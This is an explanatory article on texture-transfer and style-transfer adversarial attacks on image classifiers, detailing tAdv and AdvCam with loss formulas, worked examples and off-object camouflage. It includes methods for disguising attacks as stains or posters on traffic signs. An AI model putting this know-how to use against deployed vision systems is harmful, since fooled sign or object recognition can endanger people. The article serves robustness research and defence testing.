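# Texture-transfer and style-transfer attacks on image classifiers

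## What are texture-transfer and style-transfer attacks?

In a texture-transfer or style-transfer attack, the attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, gives all or part of it the texture or style of another image, and adjusts the result until the classifier mislabels it. A person should still name the object correctly and, ideally, notice nothing odd about the picture. Two of the main methods are tAdv, introduced in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), and AdvCam, introduced in *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020). Some newer variants alter the photograph with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Researchers use these attacks to test defences and to find out which features of a picture a classifier relies on.

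The attacks combine adversarial examples with neural style transfer, two lines of research that developed separately. The study of adversarial examples for deep neural networks began in 2013. Neural style transfer, a technique for redoing a photograph in the style of a painting such as van Gogh's *Starry Night*, dates from 2015.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function from pixels to a label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, one for the red, green and blue of each pixel. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to one:

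pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Anyone who has the network's parameters can also compute a gradient, which gives how much slightly raising each pixel value would change the probability of a chosen class. Training uses gradients to change the parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients to change the image.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that carefully computed changes, too small for people to see, could alter a network's prediction at will. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with two pictures of a panda that look identical, one of which the network classifies correctly and the other wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial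 Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. When a score is close to a weighted sum of many thousands of inputs, tiny changes to each input add up to a large change in the score if they all move it in the harmful direction.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. A narrower definition, which suits attacks on photographs, is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original class. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, such as getting a cat classified as a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Targeted success is harder to achieve, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows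 which kind of attack it counts.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. For the attacks on photographs, the important difference is whether the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the parameters.

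A black-box attacker can still get gradients, usually from a surrogate model, which is a network the attacker does have. The attacker builds the adversarial example on the surrogate and then shows the finished image to the real target. Success against a model other than the surrogate is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images made to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, far more often than chance.

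### Why some researchers dropped norm bounds

The early attacks kept their changes invisible by limiting their size. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a norm-bounded attack requires

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for some norm, that is, some way of boiling the whole list of pixel changes down to a single size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value may rise or fall by more than 8. The L₂ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L₀ counts how many values changed at all. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard attack of this kind, takes a step along the gradient and then moves the image back inside the limit, over and over.

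A norm bound is easy to check, makes attacks comparable, and helps defenders who want to prove something about their model, but it is a poor stand-in for human vision. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that turning or shifting a picture slightly makes almost no difference to a viewer but produces a large distance in norm, because nearly every pixel now holds a different value. A few well-placed changes, such as removing an important edge, make a large difference to a viewer but produce a small distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel norm fitted human perception. It also surveyed 27 widely cited papers that used pixel norms and found that half did so because other papers had.

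The same study found that several proposed replacements, including distances between a neural network's internal representations, did not match human perception well either. Style-transfer attacks measure similarity with distances of that general kind, so dropping the pixel norm is not enough to get a measure that tracks what people see.

Gilmer and colleagues added a security argument when they asked which real attackers would need an invisible change and found few convincing cases. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. This attacker needs a content-preserving change. In other settings the input only has to be non-suspicious, which means it looks real to a person who has no original to compare it with. A styled photograph ought to meet both demands, since it must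 still show the same object and must not look doctored, but a person may be able to tell it from the original when the two are side by side.

The limits of existing defences gave researchers a further reason to study changes outside the norm bound. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) list three kinds of defence that work against norm-bounded attacks: image processing that smooths away small changes, training on adversarial examples of the same norm, and methods that certify a model's robustness within the bound. None of these guarantees robustness to changes outside the bound. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) made the same point in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, noting that a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against small rotations.

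Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a model that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. Since these images need not be close to a labelled original, a panel of people would decide the true class. An attack would count only if the whole panel agreed on the class and the model confidently gave the other one. The image would have to be unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, but not a natural photograph, so an obviously edited picture of a bird would be allowed.

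Work on unrestricted attacks usually asks for more. Fazlija and colleagues turned the informal requirements into a definition, for an image x that the model f classifies correctly and a change that no pixel norm limits:

- People give x′ the same class as x.
- The model f gives x′ a different class from the one people give it.
- People's average rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the average rating for real images by no more than a tolerance Δ.

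They set Δ at 0.2 in their experiments. The comparison is with the collection the original came from, not with an ideal photograph. This matters because ImageNet, the picture collection used in most of this research, has many old, badly lit and low-resolution images. Because of the third condition, nobody can confirm an unrestricted adversarial example by calculation alone. A panel of human raters has to judge whether the image looks natural, whereas a norm can be checked with a line of code.

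### Texture as a table of products

Style transfer came out of an attempt to describe textures such as gravel or bark in numbers. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge measured textures using VGG-19, a network built to recognise objects. Each of its 16 convolutional layers slides a set of small filters over its input. A filter in an early layer may respond to diagonal edges or to a patch of a certain colour, while filters in deeper layers may respond to more complicated patterns. One filter's responses across the picture form a grid called a feature map, or channel. The first layer has 64 feature maps, and the deepest layers have 512 each. Pooling steps between groups of layers halve the width and height of the maps, so a single position in a deep layer covers a large part of the picture.

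For one layer with N channels and M positions, the feature maps form a matrix F, where Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k. A texture looks much the same all over, so a description of it should not depend on where things are. Gatys and colleagues therefore multiplied the responses of every pair of channels, position by position, and added up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

The resulting N × N table is the Gram matrix. An entry on its diagonal (i = j) measures how strongly one channel responds over the whole picture. An entry off the diagonal is large when two channels respond in the same places. These off-diagonal entries keep local detail coherent. When Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating Long-Range Consistency in CNN-Based Texture Generation*, used the diagonal alone, parts of objects ran into one another in the resulting pictures.

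The style loss measures how far apart two Gram matrices are. If G belongs to the image under construction and A to the texture source, one layer contributes

E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

and the full loss is a weighted sum over several layers. To make a new sample of a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from white noise, ran it through the network, computed the loss, and passed the gradient back through the layers to the pixels. Then they adjusted the pixels a little to lower the loss and started again. The network's parameters never change in this procedure, only the picture does.

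The output was little better than noise when the method used the Gram matrices of the first layer alone, but almost indistinguishable from the original texture when it used all layers up to the fourth pooling step. The method failed on very regular surfaces such as brick walls. Berger and Memisevic explain that each product in a Gram matrix pairs responses at a single position, so the matrix doesn't capture how one brick is positioned relative to the next. The method also failed completely on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the filters that VGG-19 learned in training are essential.

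The 2015 texture paper also describes a linear classifier trained to recognise objects from only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The right class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The Gram matrix therefore keeps nearly everything the network needs to recognise an object, even though it discards the arrangement of features. This doesn't prove that VGG-19 ignores arrangement, but it does make texture a promising target for attackers.

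### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels and four positions. Channel 1 responds with (1, 0, 2, 1) and channel 2 with (0, 1, 1, 0). The Gram entries are

- G₁₁ = 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 6
- G₁₂ = 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 + 1·0 = 2
- G₂₂ = 0·0 + 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 2

and G₂₁ equals G₁₂. Now shuffle the positions, moving both channels together, so that the third position comes first, then the first, the fourth and the second. The table compares this with a case where only channel 2 changes its order. The last column gives the content loss, which compares the two sets of feature maps position by position: it is half the sum of the squared differences from the original responses.

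| Arrangement | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁, G₁₂, G₂₂ | Content loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 6, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Both channels shuffled together | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 6, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Only channel 2 reordered | (1, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |

Shuffling both channels together changes only the order of the products in each sum, so the Gram matrix stays the same and the style loss is zero. The content loss rises to 4 because each of the eight responses now differs by 1 from the original response at the same position. In the last row, each channel is as active as before, but the two no longer peak together, so G₁₂ drops from 2 to 1.

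In the last row, the style loss is 2/256, or about 0.008, while the content loss is 1. Because the style formula averages over entries and positions while the content formula sums, you can tell little from the raw weights on the two losses about which one dominates.

### Style transfer

To repaint a photograph, Gatys and colleagues used both losses at once. They first described the method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) and refined it in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). For a photograph with feature maps P and a new image with feature maps F, in one chosen layer, the content loss is

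content loss = ½ · Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

and the procedure looks for the image that minimises

total loss = α · content loss + β · style loss

where the style loss compares the new image with a painting. The choice of layer for the content loss matters a good deal. On a low layer the loss pins down fine detail, and the result looks as if someone had laid the painting's texture over the photograph. On a higher layer, which responds more to objects than to exact pixels, edges and colours can shift to suit the painting while the houses and the river stay where they were. The 2016 paper used such a higher layer for content and five layers, from the lowest to the highest group, for style.

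The ratio α/β sets the balance between content and style. At 10⁻⁴ the output was texture with hardly anything left of the photograph, while at 10⁻¹ the photograph was plain to see and the style was faint. In general, no image fully satisfies both terms. The starting image mattered less than the ratio. The process usually began with noise, but starting from the photograph gave similar results with a slight bias towards its layout.

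Gatys and colleagues used style transfer to make art, so some of its problems mattered less to them than they do to an attacker who wants a believable photograph. When they applied the style of a picture of New York at night to a daytime picture of London, the colours and lighting transferred but the result was not fully photorealistic. They also saw low-level noise in their images, which was more noticeable when both sources were photographs than when one was a painting. They acknowledged that style has no exact definition. It includes brush strokes and colours, and might also include the composition of the scene.

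### Means and standard deviations

The Gram matrix of a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries. A much smaller description keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel's responses over all positions, for a total of 1,024 numbers in the same layer. Gatys and colleagues had found in their texture work that channel means alone, 1,024 of them over five layers, were enough to produce interesting textures.

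The theoretical case came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*. They proved that matching Gram matrices amounts to minimising a standard statistical measure of the distance between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy, with a particular choice of kernel (the function it uses to compare samples). The samples here are the lists of channel responses, one list per position. On this view style transfer makes the features of one image follow the same distribution as the features of another, and the Gram matrix is only one way of doing it. Li and colleagues tried others, among them a loss on means and standard deviations alone:

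style loss = Σᵢ [(μᵢ − μᵢˢ)² + (σᵢ − σᵢˢ)²]

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of channel i in the new image, and μᵢˢ and σᵢˢ those in the style reference. (Published versions differ in how they scale and weight the terms.) In the worked example channel 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, and channel 2 has 0.5 and 0.5. Shuffling positions leaves these untouched too. So does reordering channel 2 on its own, which the Gram matrix registers. That is the price of the cheaper description: it drops all information about which features occur together.

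It does contain information that the Gram matrix lacks. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, showed that a diagonal Gram entry, divided by the number of positions, equals σ² + μ². For channel 1 that is 0.5 + 1 = 6/4. A flat map with the value 0.707 everywhere therefore has the same Gram entry as a map that is half zeros and half ones, although the flat map has no contrast and the other has a lot. Risser and colleagues traced the uneven brightness and contrast of many synthesised textures to this ambiguity. *Scaling Painting Style Transfer* (2022) addresses it by adding means and standard deviations to the Gram loss.

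### From style transfer to attack

Turning style transfer into an attack takes one more term. Let x be the photograph, s the texture source and x′ the image under construction. The attacker minimises

total loss = a · style loss(x′, s) + b · preservation terms(x′, x) + c · adversarial loss(x′)

The adversarial loss is low when the classifier is wrong. A targeted attack usually uses −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong class. This loss is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 0.1 at p = 0.9. An untargeted attack can instead minimise the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

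The preservation terms are optional. They can include a content loss and a smoothness term, which penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels. AdvCam can use both and can also confine the change to a chosen region, whereas tAdv has no content loss and limits the texture change in other ways.

The attacker follows the procedure Gatys and colleagues used, but if the goal is to keep the photograph, it makes sense to start from it rather than from noise. The attacker computes the statistics of the texture source once. Each round then runs the current image through the networks, adds up the losses, passes the gradient back to the pixels and updates them. The attack stops when the classifier gives the wrong answer with enough confidence or it reaches the step limit. The loop can involve two networks, because the style loss needs a feature extractor, often VGG-19, and the adversarial loss needs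 a classifier to attack, which in the black-box case is the surrogate model.

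## How does tAdv transfer texture?

Before tAdv, unrestricted attacks that used image generators worked only on simpler datasets, such as handwritten digits, tiny photographs and faces. Bhattad and colleagues wanted attacks that would work on ImageNet, so they built cAdv, which recolours a photograph, and tAdv, which adds texture from a second image. tAdv follows the loop described above but measures texture differently from Gatys and colleagues.

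### The objective

tAdv is a targeted attack. For a texture source s, a chosen wrong class t and an image under construction x′, it minimises

total loss = α · texture loss(x′, s) + β · (−log pₜ(x′))

where pₜ is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to class t. The second term is the targeted adversarial loss introduced above, also known as the cross-entropy.

In the standard setting, α is 250 and β is 0.001. If the classifier initially gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy is 6.9, which adds only 0.007 to the total loss after weighting. Bhattad and colleagues chose the weights so that most of the gradient comes from the texture loss. tAdv therefore mainly transfers texture, while the cross-entropy term weakly steers the image towards the target class. They found that this term helps the image become adversarial without becoming stylised.

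### Cross-layer Gram matrices

The texture loss uses VGG-19 and the same five layers that Gatys and colleagues used for style (R11, R21, R31, R41 and R51). Each is the first convolutional layer in one of the network's five groups, read after the ReLU function has set negative responses to zero. Gatys and colleagues computed one Gram matrix within each layer, whereas tAdv multiplies responses between each layer and the next one on the list (R11 with R21, R21 with R31 and so on).

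Because of the pooling step between them, the two layers in a pair have grids of different sizes. The smaller maps therefore have to be upsampled, meaning enlarged to the size of the larger ones. The simplest way is to repeat each value in a block of two by two. If m is the layer with the finer grid, n the layer with the coarser one, and U the upsampling step, the cross-layer Gram matrix is

Gᵐⁿᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵐᵢₖ · (UFⁿ)ⱼₖ

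where i is a channel of the fine layer, j a channel of the coarse layer and k a position. An entry is large when a small-scale feature and a larger-scale feature occur in the same places.

Suppose one channel in the fine layer responds to white dots and one channel in the coarse layer responds to a long dark stroke. We use a strip with only four positions in the fine layer and two in the coarse layer to keep the sums short.

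| Arrangement | Fine channel | Coarse channel | Coarse channel, upsampled | Within-layer entries (fine, coarse) | Cross-layer entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots on the stroke | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2, 4 | 4 |
| One dot on, one off | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2, 4 | 2 |
| Dots beside the stroke | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2, 4 | 0 |
| Dots and stroke moved together | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 2, 4 | 4 |

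The within-layer entries are the same in every row, so a loss built on them is the same whether or not the dots lie on the stroke. The cross-layer entry falls from 4 to 0 as the dots move off the stroke. It returns to 4 in the last row, where the dots and stroke move together. The cross-layer matrix, like the ordinary one, does not depend on where in the picture a pattern sits.

### Why pair the layers?

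Bhattad and colleagues used cross-layer matrices because they found that these produced more natural-looking adversarial examples than within-layer ones. They took the technique from earlier work on artistic style transfer, which also provides most of the evidence for it.

tAdv's cross-layer loss, which pairs neighbouring layers, goes back to Novak and Nikulin (2016), in *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. They found no improvement from pairing every layer of VGG-19 with a single deep layer, but pairing each layer only with its neighbour gave consistent and often significant improvements, by their own visual judgement. Yeh and Tang (2018), in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations*, offered an explanation. Some styles build long patterns out of small parts, such as white spots strung along a curve. A loss that uses a separate matrix for each layer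 can match the number of spots and the number of curves without placing the spots on the curves. Yeh and Tang also found that the cross-layer loss did not need careful weighting of the individual layers. Unlike Novak and Nikulin, they saw a benefit from pairing distant layers, since their pictures looked somewhat better with all pairs than with neighbours alone.

Yeh and Tang add that the four cross-layer matrices contain only 434,176 entries, against 610,304 for the five within-layer matrices, and conclude that the cross-layer loss does better with fewer constraints. That count is misleading because a within-layer Gram matrix is symmetric, so nearly half of its entries are duplicates. The five within-layer matrices hold only 305,888 distinct numbers, while the cross-layer matrices have no such duplicates. The cross-layer loss therefore compares more distinct numbers, which may explain some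 of its advantage.

Yeh, Tang and colleagues (2019) made a more careful comparison in *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics*. Their team included Bhattad and David Forsyth, who also worked on tAdv. They scored each picture on effectiveness (how fully it took on the style) and coherence (how well the outlines of objects survived). To tie the scores to human judgement, they collected people's choices between pairs of pictures, about 7,000 on style and 1,350 on content. Then they ran each method on 300 combinations of style, photograph and style weight.

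Most methods built on within-layer matrices had lower effectiveness than the cross-layer methods, and their coherence varied more from picture to picture. Very high style weights made their results even less stable. Yeh and colleagues attribute part of this to an ambiguity that Risser and colleagues had found, in which a flat feature map and a high-contrast one can have the same Gram entry. The cross-layer matrix removes this ambiguity. For example, over four positions, a flat map of 0.707 and a map of (1, 0, 1, 0) both have a within-layer entry of 2, but multiplying each by a coarse channel that is 1 everywhere gives cross-layer entries of 2.83 and 2. The general argument treats the step from one layer to the next as linear, which is only locally true of a real network.

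The same experiments also weaken the case for cross-layer matrices. When Yeh and colleagues kept the original within-layer loss and changed only the optimisation procedure, they got one of the best methods in the comparison, with strong scores on both measures. The plain cross-layer loss did not make the top group. They concluded that the main difficulty might be the optimisation rather than the loss. The coherence score is also imprecise. It predicted which of two pictures people would find closer to the original in only 69% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. These experiments also involved repainting photographs in a style, mostly starting from noise. An attacker who makes small changes to an existing photograph faces a different problem, so the observation by Bhattad and colleagues remains the most direct evidence that cross-layer matrices help tAdv.

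### What keeps the photograph intact

Yeh and Tang also ran their cross-layer loss without a content loss, starting from a plain image in the average colour of a texture, and produced a new sample of that texture. tAdv has no content loss either, so its objective doesn't reward keeping the car or the lighthouse in the picture. If the optimiser ran long enough, it could in principle replace the photograph with texture.

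tAdv starts from the original photograph, which helps preserve its content. Every object is already in place, so only the changes need to be checked.

Another is built into the texture loss:

texture loss = Σ₍ₘ,ₙ₎ (1/C²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵐⁿᵢⱼ(x′) − Gᵐⁿᵢⱼ(s))² / std(Gᵐⁿ(x′))

The outer sum runs over the four pairs of layers, and C is the number of channels in the coarser layer. The new part is the division by the standard deviation of the victim image's Gram entries. Bhattad and colleagues introduced it to get a reasonable amount of texture into the photograph without making it look like a painting.

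Suppose two photographs each have four Gram entries, and every entry differs from the texture source's by 2, so the squared differences add up to 16 for each photograph. The entries are 2, 4, 4 and 6 in the first photograph, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and 0, 0, 8 and 8 in the second, with a standard deviation of 4. Dividing by the standard deviation, and leaving out the factor 1/C², gives a loss of 11.3 for the first and 4 for the second. A photograph with widely spread entries therefore gets a weaker push towards the new texture, much as if the attacker had lowered α for it. The published formula uses the same symbol for the photograph and the image being generated, so it is unclear whether the standard deviation stays fixed or changes at every step. If it changes, the optimiser can also lower the loss a little by spreading the entries out.

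Weakening the push only delays the damage, so it is also important to stop early. Bhattad and colleagues describe tAdv as sensitive and warn that, without good control, it turns photographs into artistic images. They therefore limit the optimiser to a small, fixed number of steps. Like ε in a norm-bounded attack, this limit helps restrict the change to the image, but it does not bound how far any pixel can move.

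### Choosing the texture source

The attacker also has to decide where the texture comes from. Bhattad and colleagues compared three rules.

| Texture source | How the attacker finds it | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random image | Any picture from a large collection | Clearly noticeable changes |
| Random image of the target class | Any picture that shows the target class | Less noticeable, but with artefacts at higher texture weights |
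| Nearest image of the target class | The target-class picture whose network features lie closest to the photograph's | Looks photorealistic |

The paper's example uses a photograph of a beacon (ImageNet's class for lighthouses) and the target class nautilus, a sea creature with a coiled shell. The classifier mislabeled the photograph under all three rules for choosing the texture source, so the choice of rule did not affect whether the attack worked on this photograph, but it greatly changed how the picture looked.

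A texture from the target class probably helps because both terms of the objective pull in a similar direction. With an unrelated texture, the adversarial term pushes the picture towards "nautilus" while the texture term pulls it towards something else. The nearest image also has Gram matrices that already resemble those of the photograph, so the optimiser has less to change. Yeh and colleagues similarly saw that, in ordinary style transfer, the style transferred better if the photograph's average channel responses were already close to those of the style image.

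They also found that the choice among their 50 style images strongly affected every method, whereas the style weight made surprisingly little difference for two of the three best methods. They called this a trap for evaluators, because a researcher can make almost any method look good by picking suitable styles. The nearest-image rule avoids hand-picking, but it needs a set of target-class images to search, and the realism it gives is weak evidence of how realistic the results would be for an attacker who has to use one particular texture.

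### Running the attack

After choosing the source, the attacker runs the usual loop with the four cross-layer Gram matrices in place of the ordinary ones. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses the last few gradients to estimate how the loss surface curves and so picks better steps than plain gradient descent. Bhattad and colleagues tested one version with a single round of 14 steps and another with up to three rounds, for a maximum of 42 steps. In the longer version, the attacker checks the classifier after each round and stops once its confidence in the target class exceeds 0.9. Most of the published results come from the one-round version.

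The attack nearly always worked in the white-box setting. With one round and α = 250, Bhattad and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 97.99% on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Another table in the paper gives 99.00% for the same setting, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. They also attacked DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with high success. VGG-19 has the same architecture as the network that measures the texture.

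A success rate near 100% is less impressive when a white-box attacker has exact gradients and tAdv puts no limit on the size of the change. It is more impressive that 14 steps were enough to reach a chosen class, even though the classifier's gradient played only a small part in them. A separate user study tested whether people still found the pictures natural.

### What the change looks like

The perturbation is the difference between the altered photograph and the original. For tAdv it is high-frequency, meaning that it consists of fine detail that varies over a few pixels. Many norm-bounded attacks also add fine detail, but theirs looks more like random noise and must be faint to go unnoticed. tAdv's changes are larger and form patterns. The companion attack cAdv instead shifts colour smoothly over whole regions.

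The texture loss probably accounts for both properties. R11 and R21 respond to fine edges and spots, so matching them changes fine detail. The cross-layer matrices link this detail to larger patterns in the picture.

The structure matters for defences designed to remove faint noise. Bhattad and colleagues tested their attacks against JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail; feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture; and an adversarially trained classifier. The attacks remained effective against all three. Bhattad and colleagues expected better defences to follow, and considered showing a new type of adversarial example more important than beating the defences of 2019.

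### Attacking image captions

tAdv also works on captioning networks, which describe a picture in a sentence. At each place in the sentence, such a network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, much as a classifier does with classes. The attacker can therefore keep the texture loss and replace the cross-entropy for a wrong class with a cross-entropy for wrong words.

Bhattad and colleagues tried this on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. An attacker can aim for an entirely different caption or for a change to only one or two chosen words, which they consider harder. In one example, tAdv replaced "stop sign" in the original caption with "umbrella is".

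## How does AdvCam hide an attack in a chosen style?

tAdv spreads borrowed texture over a whole photograph and has to stop early, before the picture turns into a painting. AdvCam allows a much stronger change but disguises it. The attacker picks the part of the picture to alter and a style reference that would look normal there, such as a stain for a street sign. AdvCam then works out a stain that also fools the classifier.

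### The loss

AdvCam minimises

total loss = style loss + content loss + smoothness loss + λ · adversarial loss

where the first three terms keep the camouflage looking right and λ sets how hard the attack pushes. Duan and colleagues keep the other settings fixed and vary only λ. For a single picture they start at λ = 1,000 and go up in steps of 1,000, to at most 10,000, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Each picture therefore gets roughly the weakest push that works. These numbers look huge next to tAdv's weight of 0.001, but AdvCam's other terms are large sums, so the two weights are not comparable.

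The style loss compares ordinary within-layer Gram matrices, as Gatys and colleagues did:

style loss = Σₗ ‖G(Fₗ(x′)) − G(Fₗ(s))‖²

Here s is the style reference, Fₗ gives the feature maps of layer l, and G computes their Gram matrix. Duan and colleagues say in their method description that they use every convolutional layer for style, but in their account of the experiments they say they use the same layers as an earlier photo style-transfer method by Luan and colleagues. Anyone repeating the work from the text alone would have to choose between the two sets of layers.

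The content loss compares the altered image with the original photograph in deeper layers, position by position:

content loss = Σₗ ‖Fₗ(x′) − Fₗ(x)‖²

The attacker can leave out the content loss when the region is small and contains nothing a viewer has to recognise, such as a patch of blank wall. The loss matters more when the region covers the symbol on a traffic sign.

The smoothness loss adds up the jumps between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

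smoothness loss = Σ √[(x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (x′ᵢ,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

A pixel that differs from one neighbour by 3 and from the other by 4 adds 5 to the loss, while a pixel in a flat area adds nothing. (The conference paper takes the neighbours from the original photograph x, apparently by mistake, since the text describes differences between pixels in the altered image.) This term is optional too, and it does little when the object and the style reference are already smooth. Duan and colleagues recommend it for printed attacks because smoother patterns worked better in front of a camera in earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

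The adversarial loss depends on the goal. If y is the correct class and t the chosen wrong class, the two versions are

- untargeted: log p_y(x′)
- targeted: −log pₜ(x′) + log p_y(x′)

The adversarial loss in the conference paper has its signs reversed, so minimising it would make the classifier more certain of the right answer. Duan and colleagues corrected the signs in a June 2020 revision, which is the version given here.

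The targeted loss equals z_y − zₜ, the score of the correct class minus the score of the target class, because both probabilities come from the same softmax and the denominators cancel. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and the target 0.01, the loss is 4.5. The loss becomes negative once the target is more probable than the correct class, but it doesn't depend on the other classes. With probabilities of 0.1 for the correct class, 0.3 for the target and 0.6 for a third class, the loss is −1.1 even though the targeted attack has failed. The attacker therefore has to check the predicted label as well as the loss.

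Newer attacks still use much the same method. *STAR*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, adds a term that preserves edges and a procedure meant to improve transfer, whereas the paper on Diff-PGD, a diffusion-based attack, objects to using one optimisation for both styling and attacking.

### The mask

To confine the change to one region, the attacker draws a mask M, a grid with 1 for every pixel inside the region and 0 for every pixel outside. After each step of the optimisation, AdvCam restores everything outside:

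x′ ← M · x′ + (1 − M) · x

The multiplication works pixel by pixel. A row of four pixels shows the effect.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 125 | 130 | 128 |
| After an optimisation step | 118 | 60 | 210 | 131 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After masking | 120 | 60 | 210 | 128 |

The outer pixels return to their original values, while the inner ones have changed by 65 and 80. A norm-bounded attack with the common limit of 8 could not make changes this large. The mask limits how many pixels AdvCam can change, but a pixel inside the mask can take any value from 0 to 255.

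The mask limits only where the image may change. The classifier still receives the whole image, and AdvCam computes the adversarial loss from its output. Duan and colleagues tested regions of different shapes and positions on two photographs, aiming to have a backpack classified as a tank and a poncho as a traffic light. The attacks succeeded with high confidence whether or not the region was at the object's centre.

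### Why a large change can pass as a stain

Unlike a norm-bounded attack, AdvCam makes visible changes, such as a stain, snow or a label, and relies on viewers finding nothing strange about them. This fits the requirement that Gilmer and colleagues called non-suspicious, since a passer-by has no clean copy of the sign to compare it with. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of attacks on real objects, notes that scrawls and patches are common on traffic signs, and gives snowflakes on a road sign as an example of how AdvCam can disguise a large change.

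The style loss helps because a Gram matrix doesn't record where features appear. A rust stain can have its darker spots in many places and still have the statistics of rust. Each arrangement gives the classifier slightly different input, so the optimiser can search for one that fools the classifier while keeping the general look of the reference. A larger region allows more arrangements, and it raised the success rate.

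In Duan and colleagues' own study, people judged AdvCam's pictures realistic about as often as those of a norm-bounded attack. But Irshad, Lee and colleagues write in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) that AdvCam's textures can still stand out on close inspection. They also argue that such methods often introduce artificial colours and textures, because they impose the statistics of the reference over a whole area. These criticisms are their own visual judgement, since they left AdvCam out of their rating study. They also have a competing method, which trains an image generator on photographs of damaged signs.

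The surroundings also matter. The 2022 survey points out that any added pattern is easy to notice on the plain, uniform surface of a traffic sign. A stain also has to stay in place for as long as the attacker wants the attack to work. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general weakness of natural-looking patches, which can look plausible by themselves but out of place on a sign, where road users have plenty of time to notice them.

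### Attacks off the object

The loss does not require the region to touch the object. VGG-19 classifies an image using features from every part of it, including the background. Each ImageNet training photograph has a single label for the whole image, so training does not directly specify which pixels correspond to the label. Flowers beside a dog can therefore affect the scores for "dog" and for every other class.

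Duan and colleagues show three examples of what they call off-target camouflage, each in a carefully chosen part of the background.

| Photograph | Where the attack is hidden | VGG-19's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Revolver | A price tag | Toilet tissue |
| Blenheim spaniel | Flowers in the background | Bearskin (a tall fur hat) |
| Minivan parked by a wall | Posters on the wall | Traffic light |

The attack leaves the spaniel and the minivan unchanged, so people will still recognise them. Viewers would have to examine the flowers or the posters to find anything wrong, and they have little reason to. However, these three examples are selected successes, and Duan and colleagues do not report how often an off-target attack works or how it compares with an attack on the object.

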